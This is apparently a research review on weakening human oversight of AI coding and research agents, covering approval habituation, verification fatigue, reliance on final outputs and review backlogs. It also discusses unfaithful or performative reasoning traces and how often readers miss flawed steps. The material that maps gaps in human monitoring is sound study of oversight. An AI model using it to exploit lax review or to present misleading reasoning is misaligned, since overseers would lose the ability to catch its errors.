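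Records of the same people over time are rarer. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes submitted by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical size of a change stayed the same, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date, which is evidence against better AI models as the explanation. Reviewers may still have learned which tasks to give an agent, and nobody measured how many defects they let through. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found no matching decline in the language of review comments, but did find a change in reviewers' behaviour.

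None of these studies can fully distinguish lost vigilance from a better way of supervising. The measurements below could, if researchers compare tasks of similar difficulty and know how often the agent is wrong.

| What to measure | If people are losing vigilance | If people are switching to watching |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors that the same users stop as they gain experience | Falls | Stays level or rises |
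| Interruption rate within automatically approved sessions | Falls with experience | Stays level or rises |
| What happens just before an interruption | Often a delay or a change of mind | Usually a mistake by the agent |
| Who approves requests without reading them | Everyone, as requests accumulate | Mainly people who watch the output |

Anthropic could make the second comparison from its existing records. The last row draws on two hypotheses that Wu and colleagues propose for future work. Both could be true, because a developer may start watching the output for good reasons and then gradually stop watching the output too.

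### Attention to plans

When Claude Code presents a plan before starting work, Anthropic reports that users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual permission requests. People can hardly be rejecting 39% of plans out of habit, so they must be paying some attention to what the plans contain. But the difference between the two rates partly reflects what people are judging. A plan can be harmless and still not be what the user wants, and rejecting one may just mean asking for a revision, so the rates don't show that people catch 13 times as many errors in plans.

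Plans are also easier to review than commands. They arrive less often, describe the work in ordinary language and come before the agent has done much that the user would have to discard. They concern the goal, which the user usually understands better than the agent does. Consistent with this, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in a typical session people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

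So people may come to focus on the plan at the start and the result at the end. Some products are already designed this way. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished code change.

A research team that checks the plan could catch a badly framed question or an unsuitable eligibility rule before the AI starts work. That check would not catch either fault in the blood pressure review. The plans to exclude trials that don't measure blood pressure and to use figures for every patient assigned to treatment were both sound, but the AI made mistakes in carrying them out.

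### The effort of checking

People stop reading each step out of habit, but also because checking is tiring, even when the AI makes the work easier overall. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Help Hurts*, tested this with 60 people who wrote Python programs for three tasks. The researchers compared working unaided with three ways of getting help from the same AI model. With AI help, participants worked faster and more accurately and reported a lower workload, but they also had to check and repair what the AI had written.

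Fan and colleagues measured this "verification load" from signs such as failed runs, long pauses, repeated rewriting and switching between windows. It partly accounted for how stress and fatigue built up from one task to the next. Most participants attended a single session, with only a small follow-up the next day. The experiment doesn't show that tired people went on to miss more errors, or how fatigue develops over months of use.

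*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased the workload when people had to understand existing code rather than write new code. People with an AI assistant still had to understand the code, and also had to compare the AI's explanation with their own. The workload increased at every level of experience. This result may be closer to research work, where a reviewer checking an AI's summary of a trial has to understand both the trial and the summary.

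Fatigue may lead people to accept work they have not properly checked. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, half of respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Those who found it demanding to handle approval requests, or to monitor agents while doing something else, tended to agree more. The correlations were weak and can't show whether the strain or the approvals came first.

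### How far this applies to research

Selection is the stage of a systematic review that most resembles a series of permission prompts. A search can return thousands of citations, most of them irrelevant. Someone who confirms an AI's exclusions one at a time would see a long run of correct decisions, just as a developer sees a long run of harmless commands. The PARIS researcher returned 72 borderline papers for the AI to decide in the first run, but ruled on all seven in the second. This fits the account above, though two runs are too few to prove anything.

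Researchers might do better or worse than Anthropic's paid testers. They may care more about a review that carries their names than the testers did about someone else's code. But the testers had to recognise an obviously dangerous command, whereas a wrongly excluded trial looks like any other exclusion, and a reviewer may have to open the paper to see the mistake. Researchers could therefore catch less than 13.6% of wrong exclusions.

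Developers can run code to see whether it works, which Anthropic suggests makes it easier to trust an agent and to catch its mistakes. Where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, Anthropic expects teams to move away from step-by-step approval more slowly or in a different way. That seems plausible if a team knows it can't easily verify the results, but one that treats the absence of visible errors as proof of reliability could move just as fast as software developers, with fewer chances to discover that it was wrong.

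A research team also cannot assume that an automated check would work as well on exclusions as it did on dangerous commands. The team would first have to plant wrong exclusions among correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the check stops.

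## Why checking settles on the finished output

When people check less, the checking they still do is mostly at the end. Habit and fatigue don't explain this, because a tired team could just as well read the AI's exclusions and skim the report. Teams have four reasons to focus on the finished output: a result takes less time to inspect than the steps behind it, a passed test looks like proof, AI produces work faster than people can read it, and managers and colleagues judge people by results. The strongest evidence comes from software work, though scientists who write code report similar habits.

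### A result takes less time to inspect

Checking all 100 extracted figures in the blood pressure review would take 25 hours. Reading the finished report might take one hour. The report also depends on every earlier stage, so reading it can expose a gross error from any of them. If the review concluded that the drug lowered blood pressure by 60 millimetres of mercury instead of 6, a doctor would notice at once. Someone with only an hour is therefore right to start with the report, but if the result looks plausible, they may wrongly assume that the steps were sound too.

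In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its work without evaluating it carefully. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low or they were in a hurry, and one stopped looking closely once the AI seemed to be doing a good job. Another said people who use coding agents know what the end result should be and don't care which commands produce it. A third would ask an agent to build something, then try a few functions and carry on without reading the code.

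Some of the 12 people interviewed had knowingly chosen to check less. Others realised only afterwards that they were doing so. One found that the AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which the user said "snapped me out of it". So few interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a person can exchange many messages with an AI while paying attention only to whether the result works.

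Scientists describe much the same approach to code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts, mostly from people at American universities. Each researcher described one task they had used an AI tool for and how they decided the output was acceptable. Many mentioned more than one kind of check.

| How researchers judged the AI's code | Share of accounts |
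|---|---|
| Ran it | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Used their knowledge of the field or intuition | 11.1% |
| Compared the output with an earlier result | 7.5% |
| Ran a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague or supervisor | 2.0% |

The true shares are probably higher, because O'Brien and colleagues counted a check only if the account explicitly mentioned it. The survey also dates from summer 2025, when most of these researchers used ChatGPT and very few used coding agents. Still, running the code was by far the most common check, and it may show only that the code runs without an error message. A script that analyses the wrong group of patients can do that too. Researchers also often write code to find out something they don't yet know, so they have no correct answer to compare with the output.

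The researchers' confidence in their evaluations was not reliably related to the checks they described. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task without it.

O'Brien and colleagues cite an observational study in which 22 professional data analysts began by looking at what the AI had done rather than at the result. Once something seemed wrong, they asked whether the data made sense. But their task was to verify the AI's analysis, whereas most researchers check code while working toward another goal.

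Researchers and developers also seem to decide for themselves what to check. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers' oversight of coding agents as ad hoc and evolving. In the scientists' accounts, too, checking was informal and mostly solitary. If no procedure requires a person to check an intermediate step, they have to choose to spend the extra time, often when the finished result already looks fine.

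### Why a passed test looks like proof

After the interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person did six short programming tasks, in two rounds of three, with a coding agent that wrote one function per task. In each round, one function was correct, one contained a silent defect and one failed visibly.

Participants had to run automated checks on each solution and get a pass before moving on. Both the correct code and the silently defective code passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before accepting the code, participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

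One task was to calculate what each member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds and ignoring cancelled charges. The defective code also ignored refunds. An example with invented amounts shows why an ordinary test could miss this mistake.

| Charges in the test | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
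| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

Someone who runs only the first two tests sees two correct totals and learns nothing about refunds. Asking the agent to check its own code might not help. To find the defect by testing, a person has to realise that refunds might go wrong, try one, and notice that the total should be zero. They could also find it by reading the code.

This was the easiest of the six silent defects, and 9 of the 12 people who faced it fixed it. Only 1 of 12 fixed the hardest, in which the code merged two classes if one began when the other ended.

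Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results (39%). Few of the misses came from people who did no checking of their own, since participants did at least one check beyond the required one in 65 of the 71 tasks. The breakdown below follows from the counts that Dissanayake and colleagues report at each stage.

| How the silent-defect task ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
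| No check beyond the required one | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Checked a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In more than half of the 43 misses, participants ran only general checks. They ran a test that revealed the defect in 35 tasks and fixed it in 26 of those. They fixed the other two defects without such a test. The hardest part was apparently working out what to test. A team that records only whether someone "checked the output" would count nearly all of these tasks as checked.

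Participants rarely suspected that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost as high for misses as for successes, so a person's confidence in an AI's work may be a poor guide to whether the work is right.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. But finding a defect may make people feel thorough. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they caught the defect (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), though they must have spent some of that time fixing it.

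Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. These rates are uncertain because the sample had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that people don't learn to check an agent's work simply by delegating to it often.

#### What a visible failure changes

Several interviewees said an obvious mistake made them pay attention again. The experiment offers some evidence that this effect is brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between.

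The second figure, 9%, comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It also looks too low to be explained by a simple loss of alertness. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure caught 39% of silent defects, so if alertness had only returned to normal, the rate should have been close to 39%. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but with so few people, chance could still explain much of it.

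More data support the improvement between rounds. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. They did extra checks about as often in both rounds, but were better at recognising a defect in the second. Learning about hidden failures may have helped, as one participant said. But everyone received the same feedback, so practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement.

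These were short tasks with little at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more if the tasks had mattered. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, far more than people would expect from a reliable agent, so users at work may have less reason to look for one. In a systematic review, the equivalent of a passed test is a statistical package that runs without an error and gives a plausible estimate, which can happen even when the input figures came from the wrong patients.

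### AI produces more than people can read

Suppose the person supervising the blood pressure review has 20 hours a month for checking. If the AI completes one review a month, the supervisor can read the report in one hour and spend 19 hours on the steps behind it. If it completes eight, the same 20 hours allow two and a half hours per review. The supervisor still needs an hour to read each report before putting their name on it, which leaves an hour and a half for the steps, about 8% of the time they got before.

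*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a software company, based on records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of changes each engineer got accepted. By April 2026 the average active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

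The company's number of changes rose 3.1 times, but its number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. Over the study, the share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

| | At the start | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
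| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

If a written comment is a sign of careful review, reviewers did more careful work in total than before but spread it over far more code. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed increased about ninefold. The company relied on automated reviewers to make up the difference, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

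Workload seems to explain this decline better than growing trust in AI does. He and colleagues compared code changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the goal was announced, changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to receive a human review, and attracted about 9% more human comments. If reviewers had simply come to trust the AI, they should have given its code less attention than other code. By the end, though, about 90% of changes carried the label, so few others remained to compare them with.

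Wider evidence suggests that reviewers can check code less closely while still reviewing the same share of changes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code changes at 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Among changes with no trace of AI use, the share reviewed by someone other than the author stayed at about 80% from early 2024 onward. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Review comments per thousand lines fell by roughly half, even on changes with no trace of AI use. Reviewers with more to read may be giving all code less attention, including code that people wrote.

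#### Did less review let more defects through?

He and colleagues found that the share of changes that undid earlier ones, known as reverts, fell slightly across the company. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or automated reviewers may have been catching the same problems.

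But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so a silent defect can remain in the code without affecting either measure. He and colleagues add that reverts become a smaller share of all changes when the total grows quickly, and that the company may have applied its AI label to safer changes. The supervisor in the earlier worked example made a similar mistake by counting only the errors they had caught.

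#### The bottleneck in research

Research may face the same problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders, and also raises the need to keep peer review functioning. It draws on a discussion with 10 of the company's researchers and engineers, so it is evidence of what they expect, not of how research teams check their work.

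A backlog of AI-generated ideas can be a sign of caution, because the team hasn't yet relied on the ideas it hasn't tested. Oversight is at risk when the team has to publish at the new pace and reduces the backlog by checking less. The supervisor with eight reports a month then has to choose which checks to skip, and it is easier to skip checking a step that nobody else will see than to skip checking the report itself.

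### People answer for results

The software company set a goal for accepted changes per engineer. That number measured the extra output but not the decline in human review. An engineer who spent an afternoon carefully reading a colleague's code added nothing to their own total, and might have reduced the colleague's by finding a reason to reject the change.

Scientists may judge their own work with AI in a similar way. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) gives the main results of the survey behind the accounts of checking described above. The survey covered 868 scientists who program. Among those who used AI, the strongest single predictor of how productive they felt was the number of lines of generated code they usually accepted at once. People who made less use of testing, code review and similar practices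 also tended to feel more productive.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientists may be measuring productivity by how much code they generate instead of by how much they validate. The evidence for this is modest. The number of lines accepted explained less than 10% of the variation in perceived productivity, and some scientists accept long blocks of code intending to rewrite them. Inexperienced programmers, who were less likely to use formal checks, may also have gained more from AI. The survey did not measure whether the code was correct.

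#### Outcome bias

Even a manager who knows how someone worked may judge the work by how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, showed this with decisions made under uncertainty. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it.

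Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The doctor knew the same facts and faced the same odds in both versions. Across all the matched cases, good outcomes raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points. In the later experiments, participants who were asked said that outcomes shouldn't affect such judgements, but outcomes still affected their ratings. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 people, also found the effect.

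Suppose one researcher approves all of an AI's exclusions from a review without reading them, and by luck they are all correct. Another researcher, working on a different review, checks a random tenth of the AI's exclusions, misses the one wrongly excluded trial, and later has to correct the published review. The second researcher supervised the AI better, since they had some chance of finding a mistake. Because of outcome bias, colleagues would probably judge the first more favourably, even if they knew what each had done.

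Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can be a reasonable clue to the quality of a decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. If a team's AI pipeline keeps no record of its exclusions or of who examined them, even a head of department who wants to reward careful checking may have only the report to judge.

The same confusion affects research on AI advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that researchers often call accepting an AI's recommendation appropriate when the recommendation turns out to be right and over-reliance when it turns out to be wrong. The paper proposes judging the strategy instead, so that deferring to the AI is appropriate if the AI can be expected to do better than the person would alone. By that standard, a reviewer could sensibly defer to otto-SR on study selection, where it kept more eligible studies than pairs of human reviewers,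 even if it turned out to be wrong about a particular trial. A reviewer who defers to a tool that can be expected to do worse than they would is over-relying on it, even when its output is right.

#### Accountability for process and for outcome

An obvious response is to hold people responsible for how they check. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for how it turned out. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that mostly favour process accountability. People who had to justify their process searched for information more thoroughly, gave probabilities that better matched how often things happened, and were less likely to persist with a failing choice because of what they had already spent on it. One proposed reason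 is that demanding good results gives people no guidance on how to achieve them.

The benefits may not carry over to a research team. Patil and colleagues note that participants usually didn't know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had reason to think broadly and prepare for any criticism. Employees often know which procedure their organisation expects and can protect themselves by following it, even if it is a poor one. A research team that requires a signature at each stage might get the signatures and little else, much as the PARIS log listed an outline as approved but recorded no decision.

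Other experiments also give mixed results. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgement on relatively simple tasks but had no such advantage on more complex ones that required combining several cues. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, found no effect on accuracy or strategy. Comparing an extracted number with a published table resembles the simple tasks, while deciding whether trials are similar enough to combine is closer to the complex ones. A requirement to justify each step may therefore help more at extraction than at analysis.

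Outcome accountability can work better than process accountability when people learn how their decisions turned out. In a ten-month forecasting tournament on world events, organisers scored some participants only on accuracy and others only on their process, including how useful other forecasters found their reasoning. The combined forecasts of those scored on accuracy were more accurate, with an average error score of 0.28 against 0.33, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2.

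Those forecasters received an accuracy score about three times a month, whenever one of their questions was settled, so they could learn which methods worked. A team that publishes a review with a missing trial may not find out for years, if ever, so a manager who judges that team on results is in practice judging whether its reports look right.

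## What happens when people read the AI's reasoning

People settle for checking the final output partly because the steps behind it take so long to inspect, so an obvious remedy is to show them those steps in readable form. Many AI models already write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before an answer. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of such models, and eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often, though products such as ChatGPT hide much of this text.

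Whether reading a model's reasoning trace helps depends on whether the trace reflects how the model reached its answer, whether its steps are correct, and whether the reader can find any faulty ones. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, exam questions and moral judgements, and none comes from research teams at work.

### Faithful traces and valid traces

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on. One test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Suppose the AI in the blood pressure review writes that a trial found a fall of 7 millimetres, and someone changes the 7 to a 3. If the AI still answers 7, it probably didn't get the number from that step. A trace is valid if its steps are correct by the rules of the subject and agree with one another and with the conclusion.

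A reasoning trace can accurately record how the model reached its answer and still contain a mistake the model relied on. It can also present a sound argument for an answer the model reached in some other way.

Traces are often unfaithful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models frequently used a hint that researchers had put in the question without mentioning it in the trace. Traces tend to be more faithful when the model needs the reasoning to get the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that nine models often settled on an answer before it appeared in the trace, then kept writing steps. Software can't yet reliably pick out the unfaithful traces. According to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), none of the automatic measures tested did detectably better than chance when the model's answer was wrong,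 which is when a reviewer would most need them.

Validity is easier to measure when a program can check every step. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small language models on artificial school mathematics problems that can be checked this way. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid reasoning traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, the models got 58% right, but 31.6% of those right answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces had correct arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, so someone who checked only the arithmetic would have missed the error.

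Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on partly scrambled traces. It did about as well on the hardest problems (60%), although none of its traces passed the check. These models are tiny by current standards, so we can't infer much about commercial ones from the percentages. But the results show that a correct answer is weak evidence of correct steps, especially on unfamiliar problems.

Readers also struggle to tell which steps influenced the model's later reasoning. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) asked people to identify which earlier step had influenced a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A reviewer with time to check only a few steps could therefore easily choose the wrong ones.

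### A trace with a missing premise

Suppose the AI is extracting a figure for the blood pressure review, and its trace for one trial contains these steps:

1. The review needs the drug's effect in everyone assigned to treatment.
2. The results table gives an average fall of 9 millimetres with the drug and 2 with the placebo.
3. The difference is 9 − 2 = 7.
4. The figure to enter is 7.

The first three steps are true. The fourth follows only if the table covers everyone assigned to treatment, but it covers only the patients who completed treatment. The correct figure is 4, which comes from another table.

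To find this error, a reader has to ask which patients the table covers and then open the paper. Other versions of the mistake would be easier to notice. If the AI described the table in one step as covering only patients who completed treatment and treated it in a later step as covering everyone, the reader could see the contradiction without opening the paper. If the AI had falsely stated that the table covered everyone, the reader would at least have a specific claim to check.

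### Which flaws readers notice

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested all three kinds of flaw with 800 online workers. Each person saw one image with a short description of a social situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step (an omission), added a conflict between steps (a contradiction) or inserted an invented detail (a hallucination). Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

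The researchers also varied whether the verdict matched an existing set of human judgements, which the table treats as correct.

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | When the verdict was right | When the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

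Readers missed about 60% of omissions, even though a question had just prompted them to look for errors. Park and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder to catch than contradictions and hallucinations because the reader has to notice something that isn't in the text. Readers may also assume that the AI left out a step because it was too obvious to mention. That assumption is sometimes reasonable, so a few of the planted omissions may not have been real failures of reasoning.

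When the verdict was wrong, readers reported more errors in both flawed and sound reasoning. Omissions raised the share of readers reporting an error by 27 percentage points (from 4% to 31%) when the verdict was right and by 21 points when it was wrong. A wrong verdict apparently made readers more likely to criticize the reasoning but no better at telling whether a step was missing. In a research team, a surprising result may therefore lead people to distrust the steps behind it without helping them find the faulty one.

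Agreement with the verdict correlated closely with trust (0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People who agreed more or trusted more also reported fewer errors, but these correlations were weaker. When participants missed a planted flaw, their average trust was almost the same as for sound reasoning (3.12 versus 3.23 on a seven-point scale). When they noticed one, it was 1.99. The study doesn't show that agreeing with a verdict makes people read less carefully, since finding an error could also reduce agreement.

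The wording of the reasoning also affected how often participants reported errors. They did so in 40.5% of cases when the AI used confident phrases such as "it is evident that" and in 50.4% when it used cautious ones, though their trust hardly changed.

AI models had similar trouble with omissions. Six models, given the same question as the human readers, caught between 30% and 68% of them. A prompt that specifically asked about missing steps raised the rate to 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound explanations, so a team using such a checker would have to investigate many false alarms.

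People don't agree on how to prove a moral verdict, so they may rely on their own opinion of the answer more than they would when judging a number from a trial. The results are therefore better evidence about which flaws are hard to see than about how many a researcher would miss.

### Whether a trace exposes a wrong answer

If the trace makes a reader suspicious enough to reject the answer, they may not need to find the faulty step. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

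The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was right, or one arguing for and against it. The summary is the most realistic condition, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users summaries instead of the full traces.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
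|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than those who saw nothing, but no more wrong ones. This only partly supports Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. The trace still failed as a safeguard, since its readers accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only the arguments in favour raised acceptance of wrong answers. Each figure in the last column rests on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

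People shown the arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often. Yet overall they judged 60.4% of answers correctly, the same as people shown the full trace.

Participants also rated whether the trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct less often when they found it helpful (55.8% versus 66.7%). Feeling that they had followed the reasoning was therefore a poor sign that the answer was right, and may have mostly reflected how easy the trace was to read.

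Seeing an AI's reasoning can also make people defer to it more when they know something it doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), researchers told participants that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, which the participants had. Those who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI in 77.3% of their final decisions, and those who saw extensive reasoning agreed in 81.7%. Agreement was 81.3% among those who saw a brief version, so people seem to have responded more to the presence of reasoning than to its detail.

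### Whether a better layout helps

Traces can run to thousands of words, so part of the problem may be how they are displayed. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats with 50 people recruited in university classes. The problems covered arithmetic, factual questions and logic. In the error-finding part, each person judged one trace in each format. Some traces were correct, and others had a planted error.

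| Format | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in a correct trace | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Smaller problems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

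The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst for finding errors. Participants most often named the format that split the problem into smaller ones as the best for locating mistakes, but it produced the most false alarms. A developer who chose a format based on user preference could therefore make checking worse. The exact rates are uncertain because each format's two error-finding figures together come from about 50 judgements.

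The 95.5% figure also does not indicate how well people would check a research pipeline. The traces averaged about four steps, and the planted errors were all wrong calculations or false premises. Lim and colleagues did not test whether people noticed missing steps, the flaw that Park and colleagues' readers found hardest to spot.

In another experiment, more structure helped. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 people each check ten explanations of school mathematics problems. With plain text, participants detected 73.5% of errors and took 64.7 seconds per problem. With an interactive diagram that linked each quantity to the ones it came from, they detected 85.6% and took 57.9 seconds. There were nine kinds of error, including missing steps.

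Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and added colours to match each number with its place in the problem. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so the reasoning itself varied in length and wording. Structure may help readers when it lets them compare a step with its source, and hinder them when it adds more text to read, but neither study tested this directly.

Zhou and colleagues also drew their explanations from a set of 500, of which 450 contained an error. Participants therefore had much more reason to look for errors than people using a reliable AI do.

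In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested a system that divides a long reasoning trace into labelled phases with short summaries that readers can open to see the original text. Eighteen people each used two visual layouts and the raw text, with a different problem for each format. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the visual layouts (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for raw text) and reported less mental effort. The time they took did not differ significantly. All but one preferred a visual layout.

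This is evidence that layout can make a trace easier to understand, but not that it helps people catch errors. Felder and colleagues planted no errors, and in each layout 16 or 17 of the 18 participants judged the answer correctly. Participants rated the reasoning as slightly more logical in one of the visual layouts (a median of 5 out of 5, versus 4 for raw text). If that difference is real, a clearer display could make people trust the reasoning more even when it is no better.

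### Making the answer cheaper to verify

*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, offers a reason for results like these. It argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the answer. Their example is an AI that says whether a maze has a route to the exit. If it only says "yes", a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If it also draws the route, the person can check in seconds whether the line crosses a wall.

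Most explanations don't save the reader the work of checking the AI's answer. An AI that classifies a film review as positive might highlight the sentence praising the special effects. The highlight shows what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to learn whether the writer liked the film.

Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others, the combination did not do better, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanation had made the difference. Fok and Weld made their judgments about verification when the results were already available, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

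For a single decision, faithfulness is arguably less important than verifiability. When the AI gives a page number and table row for an extracted figure, a reviewer can look the figure up even if the model found it in some other way.

The earlier rule for when a check is worth making shows how much this can matter. The first row below repeats the earlier example. All three rows use invented values, and each error caught still saves 20 hours.

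| What the AI supplies | Time per check | Errors revealed | Error rate above which checking saves time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 15 minutes | 40% | 3.1% |
| The figure and a long trace that doesn't help find errors | 25 minutes | 40% | 5.2% |
| The figure, its exact source and the patients it covers | 5 minutes | 80% | 0.5% |

If the AI gets 5% of figures wrong, spending ten extra minutes on an unhelpful trace makes checking no longer worthwhile. A persuasive trace could do more harm by lowering the reviewer's estimate of the error rate without changing the true rate.

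Most of the experiments fit this argument. People found errors well in short arithmetic problems, where they could check each step themselves, and did better still when a diagram made the comparison quicker. They did poorly with exam problems they couldn't solve. In the moral scenarios, where nothing could settle whether the verdict was right, people trusted the AI more when they agreed with it. The argument also accounts for omissions, because a trace doesn't make it quicker to check a premise that isn't in it.

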